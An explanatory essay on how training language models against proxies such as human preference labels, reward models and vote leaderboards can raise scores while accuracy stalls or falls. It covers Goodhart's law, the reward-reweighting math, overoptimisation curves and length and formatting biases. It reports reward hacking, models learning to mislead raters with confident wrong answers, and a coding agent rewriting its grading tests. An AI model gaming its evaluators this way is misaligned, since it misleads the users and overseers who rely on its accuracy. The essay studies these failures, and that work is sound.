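# How Optimising Proxy Metrics Teaches Language Models to Sound Right Rather Than Be Right

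## How language models are trained and ranked on substitutes for correctness

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The developers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude want the resulting answers to be correct, but for many questions nobody can check correctness at the scale that training needs. So developers train models, and the public ranks them, on things that are easier to measure, such as which answer a person preferred, what score an automatic grader gave, or how many votes a model won. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want. Proxies agree with correctness often enough to be useful. When they disagree, training rewards the answer that scores better on the proxy, and one predictable result is that a model's answers become more convincing without becoming more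 accurate.

Suppose a rater is comparing two answers to the question of what `round(2.5)` returns in Python 3. The first reads, in full, "2. Python rounds a half to the nearest even number," which is correct. The second wrongly gives 3, under a bold heading, with a sentence on the usual rounding rule and three correct examples: `round(2.4)` is 2, `round(2.6)` is 3 and `round(3.5)` is 4. The rater is in a hurry, remembers the usual rule from school, glances at the examples and marks the second answer as better, without taking the ten seconds needed to run the line in Python.

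Readers sometimes prefer wrong answers that sound right. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and found that more than half were incorrect. Participants in its user study preferred the human answers overall, but occasionally chose a wrong ChatGPT answer because of its articulate style and its assertive, seemingly sound logic. The error rate applies to a 2023 model, not to current ones, but readers can make the same mistake with newer models.

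### The training pipeline

Training starts with text prediction. Developers split a very large body of text, much of it from the web, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each token that actually came next. The resulting "base" model holds a great deal of information but is poor at answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The training objective favours true statements over false ones only when the true ones are more likely, which they often are.

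The training that follows is called post-training, and it begins with imitation. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the same next-token training on the answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe many later models build on, used roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. Imitation teaches the question-and-answer format, but because it only provides answers to copy, it gives no signal about which of the model's own answers are better.

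Comparisons supply that signal. A rater reads a prompt with two answers and marks one as better. Much of the method's appeal is that choosing between two answers is far easier than writing a good one. But as Lambert points out, the rater only has to prefer the chosen answer to the other one, and both may be wrong. The dataset also records very little about the judgement. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), it typically holds the prompt, the two answers, a label for the winner and often a timestamp, but it does not reliably identify the rater. In its early work, Anthropic let raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but then reduced the mark to a binary label. A label on the `round(2.5)` pair therefore looks the same whether the rater ran the code or skimmed the answers. The rater may also be another language model. *I would rather quit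 NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) lists GPT-4-class models as the judges for two widely used open datasets, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, and people as the judges for two others, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, a score, for a given prompt and answer. The scores get their meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the probability that a judge prefers A is

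P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^a turns this into 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). The result depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by lowering the loss −log P(chosen beats rejected) for each pair. Suppose the model at first scores the correct answer to the rounding question one point above the polished wrong one, but the rater chose the polished one. The model gave that choice a probability of 27%, for a loss of 1.31. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.31, so training pushes the polished answer's score up and the correct answer's score down. Over many thousands of pairs, training rewards whatever features the winning answers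 tend to share, which will include correctness when raters notice it and may include headings and length.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests how far a reward model has picked up such habits. It starts from pairs of a better and a worse answer (in mathematics and code, a right one and a wrong one), both long and formatted. OpenAI's GPT-4o stripped the formatting from each answer and then summarised the result, which gave each answer a short version, a long plain version and a long formatted version. Pairing each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one makes nine match-ups. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the benchmark counts three of these as "hard", those in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The rounding question is a pair of this kind. A reward model that scores substance should do well on the hard pairs as well as the easy ones.

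Vote leaderboards use the same formula. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The leaderboard gives each model a single strength score fitted to all of its votes, whereas a reward model scores each answer separately. In both cases, the scores estimate how often people will choose one model or answer over another, but the formula has no term for whether they chose correctly.

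Reinforcement learning is the step that puts the reward model to use. The model in training, now called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT). The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, the policy could drift a long way from the fairly capable model it started as, so developers subtract a penalty for distance:

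maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer that the policy writes, *r* the reward model's score, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the policy often gives answers that the starting model would rarely give. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become eight times as likely carries a penalty of 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21, which is small compared with a reward gap of 1. The penalty is also the same whether the policy moves towards a wrong answer or equally far towards a right one.

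Comparisons, a reward model and penalised optimisation together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation, a later variant, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the labelled pairs. By 2026 several laboratories were also training separate specialists and merging them into one model; Kimi K3 combines nine. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which DeepSeek's R1 made popular in 2025, replaces the learned score with a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. This automatic check replaces the hurried rater for the tasks it covers. Much of what people ask for, such as advice, explanation and summaries, has no such check, and R1's own training ends with a stage that uses preference reward models again for general use. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about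 style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

### Correctness, approval and training reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave separate symbols to three quantities that discussions of training often merge. Correctness, R*, is whether an answer is right according to a trusted check, which may be gold labels, a full set of tests, or several experts with no time limit. Human approval, R-human, is whether a person with limited time and information judges the answer right or good. Training reward, R-train, is the automatic score that the policy learns to raise, which developers often build to imitate human approval. For the polished answer about `round(2.5)`, R* is zero, R-human is favourable, and R-train will be high if the reward model has learned from raters like the one who approved it.

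When people rate answers, they do not always favour the correct one. Under time pressure they take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper on confident falsehood in language models, adds that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty or decline to answer, so a hedged, accurate answer can lose to a confident one that is slightly wrong. If that is common, training on these ratings teaches models to favour assertion even when every rater acts in good faith.

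Training reward also differs from rater approval, partly because a label may not accurately record what the rater thinks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts suspect ratings by their likely cause. Some swing from 10 to 100 with no plausible basis for any preference, and the paper proposes dropping these from training. Others depend on how the rater reads the answer. For example, a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54, since it can be read as balanced or evasive. The usual fitting method assumes that each pair of answers has one stable probability of A being preferred, and treats disagreement as noise around it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesises instead that the rater's own condition shifts and changes the labels. Existing datasets record too little about raters to test this easily.

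Even with perfect labels, a reward model may misscore answers unlike those it was trained on, and the policy can learn to exploit those errors. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because an accident of reward-model training gives those tokens high scores. This failure raises only R-train. Anyone who reads the output rejects it, and the harm can stop there, as Wen and colleagues observe. The polished rounding answer is worse because it raises both R-train and R-human, so the model will appear to be improving to a developer who monitors only those two.

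None of this requires the model to intend to deceive. The update rule makes high-scoring answers more likely, regardless of why they scored well. A model can learn to answer questions about `round(2.5)` in the style that scores well without any internal representation that the correct result is 2. *The Polite Liar* makes the same point about code that has correct syntax but calls functions that do not exist, which a model writes because raters rewarded it for producing what looks like knowledge. Wen and colleagues call this kind of misleading persuasiveness U-Sophistry, where the U stands for "unintended". It means unintended by the developers, so the term leaves open what, if anything, corresponds to intention inside the model.

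### Preference, belief and persuasion

The claim that people find a model convincing can rest on any of several measurements. RLHF and leaderboards rely on preference, meaning which of two answers a person chooses. A rater can prefer one answer while thinking both are wrong, and may pick the formatted answer for its layout while doubting its content.

Measuring whether people believe wrong answers requires a different set-up. The experimenter shows one answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the verdict with a gold label. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and Wen and colleagues built their experiment around it. Approval alone is misleading because it can rise when evaluators simply accept more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and evaluators accept 50 of its right answers and 12 of its 40 wrong ones. Approval is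 62% and the false positive rate is 30%. If the only change after training is that evaluators accept 22 of the wrong answers, approval rises to 72% and the false positive rate to 55%, while accuracy stays at 60%.

Political scientists and psychologists define persuasiveness as how far a text or conversation moves people's stated beliefs compared with a control group that did not see it. Someone who already thought that `round(2.5)` was 3 and accepts the polished answer adds to the false positive rate without changing their opinion. The short correct answer might change it a lot. High persuasiveness alone is therefore not evidence of error, and a leaderboard win does not show that anyone changed their mind.

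### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the monetary measure that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on university audits, *‘Improving ratings’*, and is quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*. The American psychologist Donald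 Campbell arguably stated a version first, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Campbell held that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors by their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to the test.

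Wen and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to RLHF, saying that human approval becomes a less accurate evaluation once it is the target of training. But the law explains little. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. A developer can't use the law to work out how far to optimise against a reward model before it stops being a useful guide, or whether accuracy will then level off or fall.

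## Why strong optimisation of a useful proxy can lower accuracy

Proxies fail under optimisation for different reasons. Depending on the reason, a model's accuracy may improve by less than its scores suggest, or end up worse than before training. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that they often occur together.

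### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's quality plus a random error. The answers with the highest scores will tend to be good answers that also had lucky errors, so on average their quality falls short of their scores. A developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the top-scoring one is partly selecting for luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the shortfall for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The share of a score's lead over the average that reflects real quality is

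Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this loss as unavoidable for any inexact measure. But some of the extra score always reflects quality, so a higher score still points to a better answer, and this kind of noise makes gains smaller than the scores suggest without causing losses.

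Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes answers outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Suppose the longer answer was usually better in the labelled data, and no answer was longer than a page. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" will keep raising its score for answers of five or ten pages. Gao and colleagues mention seeing trained policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and regressional Goodhart to interpolation. It adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

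In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal correlate only because of how answers are normally written. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so selecting long answers from ordinary ones will find many good ones. Training a model to add words makes its answers longer without making them more informative, and the method fails at any length, not only at extremes. The polished answer about `round(2.5)` has the same defect. Careful writers often include worked examples, but adding three correct examples to a wrong answer does not correct it.

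Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A company that tunes its model to a public test is acting like the breeders. A coding agent that rewrites the tests used to grade it produces a similar result, whether or not it has goals. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes test rewriting in its survey of such behaviour.

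### How penalised optimisation reweights answers

The training objective given earlier, reward minus a penalty for KL divergence, has an exact solution, which shows when accuracy will fall. Take a single prompt, and write λ for the weight on the penalty (the earlier formula used β). The policy π should maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sums run over all possible answers *y*, and π₀ is the starting model. At the best policy, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. Each unit of probability added to answer *y* changes the total by r(y) − λ log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − λ, so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Call it *c*. Solving for π(y) gives π₀(y) times e^(r(y)/λ) times a constant that does not depend on the answer, or

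π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the same formula in an economic analysis of when to build preferences into training. The new policy is the old one, with each answer's probability multiplied up or down according to its reward.

A small λ magnifies the effect of small differences in reward. If one answer scores 0.1 more than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.7 when λ is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.01. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds at any λ. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. If the starting model writes the fabricated proof twice as often as the valid one, the optimal policy will too.

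To see what happens to quality, let t = 1/λ stand for the strength of optimisation. At t = 0 the policy is the starting model, and it moves away as t grows. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating with respect to t shows that each answer's probability changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − E[r])

where E[r] is the average reward under the current policy. Answers that score above the current average gain probability and the rest lose it. Now let q(y) be the quality of an answer. Multiplying the rate by q(y) and summing over all answers gives the rate at which expected quality changes:

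dE[q]/dt = E[q·r] − E[q]·E[r] = Cov(q, r)

The covariance is positive when answers with above-average rewards also tend to have above-average quality. If q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then E[q] is the model's accuracy, call it *a*, and the covariance simplifies to

a(1 − a) × (mean reward of right answers − mean reward of wrong answers)

Accuracy therefore rises only while the model's current right answers receive a higher reward, on average, than its current wrong answers. A developer who tests a reward model on the starting model's answers learns only the sign of the covariance at t = 0, and the sign can change later.

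The average reward does not show this change. Replacing *q* with *r* turns the covariance into the variance of the reward, which cannot be negative, so the expected reward never falls, even when accuracy does. Real training only approximates this path, since algorithms take noisy steps and adjust one set of parameters for all prompts.

### A three-answer example

Gans illustrates the reversal with a model that has three possible answers to a prompt. The good and middling answers each start with a probability of 0.49, and the bad one starts with 0.02. Their qualities, meaning the probability that each is acceptable, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad answer narrowly gets the highest reward.

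Before training, expected quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. To find the policy at λ = 0.03, it helps to subtract 0.62 from all three rewards first, which cancels out in Z. The unscaled weights are then

- good answer: 0.49 × e^0 = 0.490
- middling answer: 0.49 × e^(−0.14/0.03) = 0.49 × 0.0094 = 0.0046
- bad answer: 0.02 × e^(0.02/0.03) = 0.02 × 1.948 = 0.0390

They add up to 0.5336. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.918, 0.009 and 0.073, and an expected quality of 0.918 × 0.9 + 0.009 × 0.6 + 0.073 × 0.4 = 0.861. The same steps for other values of λ give the rest of the path.

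| λ | P(good) | P(middling) | P(bad) | Expected reward | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.918 | 0.009 | 0.073 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Towards 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

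At first, nearly all the change comes from the good answer replacing the middling one, and the reward model ranks those two correctly. Once the middling answer has almost gone, the reward can rise further only if the bad answer replaces the good one. The covariance starts at about +0.010 and reaches zero near λ = 0.035, when the bad answer still has a probability below 7%. Below about λ = 0.008, the model is worse than it was before training.

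The reward model in this example would pass an ordinary check. If a developer drew pairs of different answers from the starting model, the reward model would rank about 92% of them correctly. It misranks only pairs that include the bad answer, which the starting model rarely produces.

### Curves from human and simulated judges

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model and needs no training. The model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In the three-answer example, expected quality rises to 0.84 at n = 4, then falls to 0.76 at n = 16 and 0.47 at n = 100, because a hundred draws have an 87% chance of including the bad answer. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so researchers can compare best-of-n and reinforcement learning on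 the same scale.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of this rise and fall in language models. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, optimising several policies against the same reward model with penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with ones that people had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually the two became negatively correlated, so labellers tended to prefer the policies that the reward model scored lower.

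The same researchers also found that ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference text, became less useful as the model improved. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained only by imitation. For summaries from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance, while the learned reward models still agreed with labellers on 62%. In best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE scores than with reward model scores.

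Moderate optimisation was still useful. Labellers preferred a small feedback-trained model's summaries to the reference texts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. They also rated the feedback-trained models higher on accuracy, defined as whether the post supports the summary's statements.

Human labels cost too much to trace the whole curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues simulated the humans. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and declared its scores the truth, or "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-series policies against the proxies and watched the gold score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting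 model, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

with different constants *a* and *b* for each method and reward model. The constant *a* governs the early gain and *b* the later loss. Setting the slope of the best-of-n curve to zero puts its peak at d = a/2b. The curve returns to zero at d = a/b, so by this formula a policy is worse than an untouched model once it has gone more than twice as far as the best stopping point. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the return to zero comes 2.7 times further out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

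Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the gold score peaked higher. More comparison data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same distance.

Strengthening the KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy achieved at a given distance. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early, although this result may depend on the training settings. The reweighting formula suggests the same result, since λ determines how far a policy moves along the path but does not change the path itself. Training a new reward model on the policy's latest answers can change the path. If a developer retrains the reward model *k* times at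 equal intervals, and *a* and *b* stay the same, the fitted curve predicts a gain of b·d·log k in the final gold score.

Gao and colleagues attribute *a*'s shortfall from the proxy's own slope to regressional Goodhart, and the *b* term mostly to extremal Goodhart. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the curves might break down for stronger models. A more basic limit is that the experiment's gold judge was a model trained to imitate human approval, so its score represents R-human, not correctness, and the curves show training reward diverging from simulated approval. If raters also approve wrong answers that look right, the gold score could keep rising after accuracy starts to fall. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this second source of error.

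Mathematics problems with known answers let researchers measure accuracy directly instead of using a stand-in. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n sampling to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using several different reward models. Accuracy rose and then fell as *n* grew. As a remedy, the paper proposes subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score, so that unfamiliar answers lose points.

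### Rare, very large errors

A KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting model, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this does not protect against over-optimisation if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the reward as V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

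Suppose the starting model's answers have an error above *t* with probability 1/t³. A policy that behaves like the starting model 99% of the time and otherwise gives answers with errors above 1,000 raises the average reward by at least about 10. The divergence is only about 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹), or 0.16. If the threshold is instead a million and the policy gives such answers once in 100,000 times, the gain is still about 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. Raising the threshold further and giving such answers more rarely can bring the divergence as close to zero as one likes, and the same method can produce larger gains. Nearly every answer is still one that the starting model would have given, so the average true value hardly changes as long as V itself is not heavy-tailed. If the probability of an error above *t* were e^(−t), both policies would have a divergence of about 10, and the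 penalty would work as intended.

By contrast, the same paper proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence helps because if V and X are independent among the starting model's answers, they remain independent after reweighting by e^((V + X)/λ). The covariance of V with the reward is then the variance of V, which cannot be negative, so by the covariance condition the expected true value never falls as the penalty weakens.

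The theorem about heavy tails therefore probably does not explain the observed curves. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that scores looked light-tailed on ordinary model outputs. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added only about 0.02 to the reward, at a divergence of about 13. The gold score in the 2022 experiments fell anyway, so they conclude that the most likely cause is dependence between error and value. They cannot rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models or in parts of the output space they did not search. The three-answer example has this dependence, because its reward model underrates the good answer by 0.28 and overrates the bad one by 0.24.

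The assumption that errors are independent of true value is hard to replace with a more realistic one. Requiring only that the error average zero at every level of quality is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes sizeable errors on answers within one unit of the average but none on the rest. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from near-average answers with large positive errors. As the developer raises the score threshold, the average true value of the answers that pass it tends to no more than 1, whereas with independent errors it would have grown without limit.

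El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Catastrophic Goodhart, despite its name, is closer to the weak law, since the policy ends up no better than the starting model. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment without the independence assumption.

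### When the fall comes and when it does not

A decline is common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran tens of thousands of small simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid to reach a goal, in which they knew the true reward and trained on a distorted version of it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the chosen tasks and distortions, and none of the tasks involved language, so it does not estimate how often this happens to chatbots.

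Their explanation is geometric. The frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each situation can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The possible policies then fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in that space. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, both rewards rise at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can only move along it, in a direction that still increases the proxy. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from that of the true reward, the true reward starts to fall. Something similar happens in the three-answer example when the middling answer's probability approaches zero. Since it can't fall below zero, further training shifts probability from the good answer to the bad one.

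This picture also gives a rule for when to stop optimising. If a developer can put an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, they can stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below a threshold that depends on that limit. The true reward is then guaranteed not to have started falling. The rule prevented every decline in the simulations, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of task, because it stops whenever any true reward consistent with the limit might begin to fall. To set the limit, a developer also needs some trustworthy way of judging answers.

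*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) describes the rise and fall as an inevitable property of a broad class of methods that use a reward model when generating answers, including best-of-n. Some proxies never do harm, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the same analysis also covers steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions. For instance, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so it does no damage at any *n*.

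Wahi calculates the effect of optimisation exactly for a model with five possible outputs. When the scoring rule overrates two rare, poor outputs, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 before falling. A second rule makes its largest error on a worthless output that the model already produces half the time. Under this rule, the covariance is negative from the start (about −0.03), and quality falls as soon as optimisation begins. A policy can therefore get worse without moving far from its starting model if the evaluator overrates a wrong answer that is already common.

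A limit on KL divergence still gives a weak guarantee. If the proxy's errors lie within a range of width M, the average gap between proxy and true reward can change by at most M × √(KL/2). With M equal to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even best-of-4 sampling could shift the gap by up to 0.56. At a divergence of 2 the bound is 1, which rules out nothing, and the largest best-of-n runs in the 2022 experiments reached a divergence of about 10.

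Sometimes accuracy stays the same while the score rises sharply. Wahi reports that in a production system, an automated process rewrote a model's instructions, and another model judged whether the resulting explanations matched the reference reasoning. When one rewrite adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change.

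## What human raters and reward models favour besides correctness

Raters and reward models favour features other than correctness, such as length, formatting, an assertive tone, stated confidence and agreement with the user, which has its own literature. Wrong answers with more of these features can earn as much reward as right ones, and training then stops improving accuracy. Fitting a reward model can also amplify a preference. For example, raters may slightly prefer long answers, the reward model fitted to their choices may reward length much more strongly, and the policy will then write longer answers.

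### Length

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters' quality scores rose with answer length until repetition became a problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In experiments that varied the length of the explanation but not the answer, longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even though the extra length did not make it more accurate.

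*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the preference for longer answers in three datasets and in the reward models trained on them. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. Stack used upvotes on technical forums in place of ratings, and RLCD used pairs in which a model had written one answer under instructions to do badly. The data favoured length mildly, with the longer answer winning 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. The reward models' preference was much stronger. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

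Reward models seem to amplify the preference for longer answers because of how they learn. On most training pairs, they never became confident either way. Where they did, the preferred answer was usually the longer one, and when they were confidently wrong, they had nearly always picked the longer answer. Length is easier to detect in noisy labels than factual errors are.

Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 59 to 94 on RLCD and from 203 to 257 on Stack. To see how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards within each band before and after training. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so 98% of the gain came from the shift to longer answers. The share was 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack, where the starting answers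 were already close to the length limit. The WebGPT figure is imprecise because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 85%. The shares attributed to length also include the effect of anything that tends to come with it, such as useful detail.

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. A panel of OpenAI models, used in place of human raters, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 64% on RLCD and 59% on Stack. Answers from training with the learned reward model were preferred 58%, 63% and 58% of the time. The panel may have favoured length itself, but that cannot fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%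 of WebGPT comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers by adding more description.

Newer reward models do not all prefer longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited four reward models from near the top of a leaderboard and an older one built on DeBERTa. For each school mathematics problem, they generated a concise correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a wordy correct answer of about 480 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the right and wrong answers were of similar length, but picked the right answer far more often when it was wordy. Several of the newer models were more likely to rank the wrong answer above the right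 one when the right one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

### Formatting and familiar styles

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures formatting by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold text, and treats all three as features that reward models exploit. According to Wang and colleagues, policies pick up such features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. A policy can add a heading to any answer, right or wrong. People respond to formatting too, which is why some leaderboards based on public votes adjust for it.

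*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports RM-Bench results for five widely used reward models. They ranked between 82% and 91% of the easy pairs correctly but only 37% to 50% of the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Random guessing would have matched or beaten all five on the hard pairs. The elaborate answers are often longer as well as more formatted, so the gap reflects both length and formatting.

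Zhu and colleagues mainly studied a different bias, in which reward models overrate everything that certain language models write. They had the five reward models score many models' answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard test set, and compared the average scores with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. The two correlated strongly overall, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained with preference optimisation, sometimes scored above models that voters rated much higher. The other overrated models had also been trained this way, as one would expect if preference optimisation teaches models the features that reward models in general overvalue.

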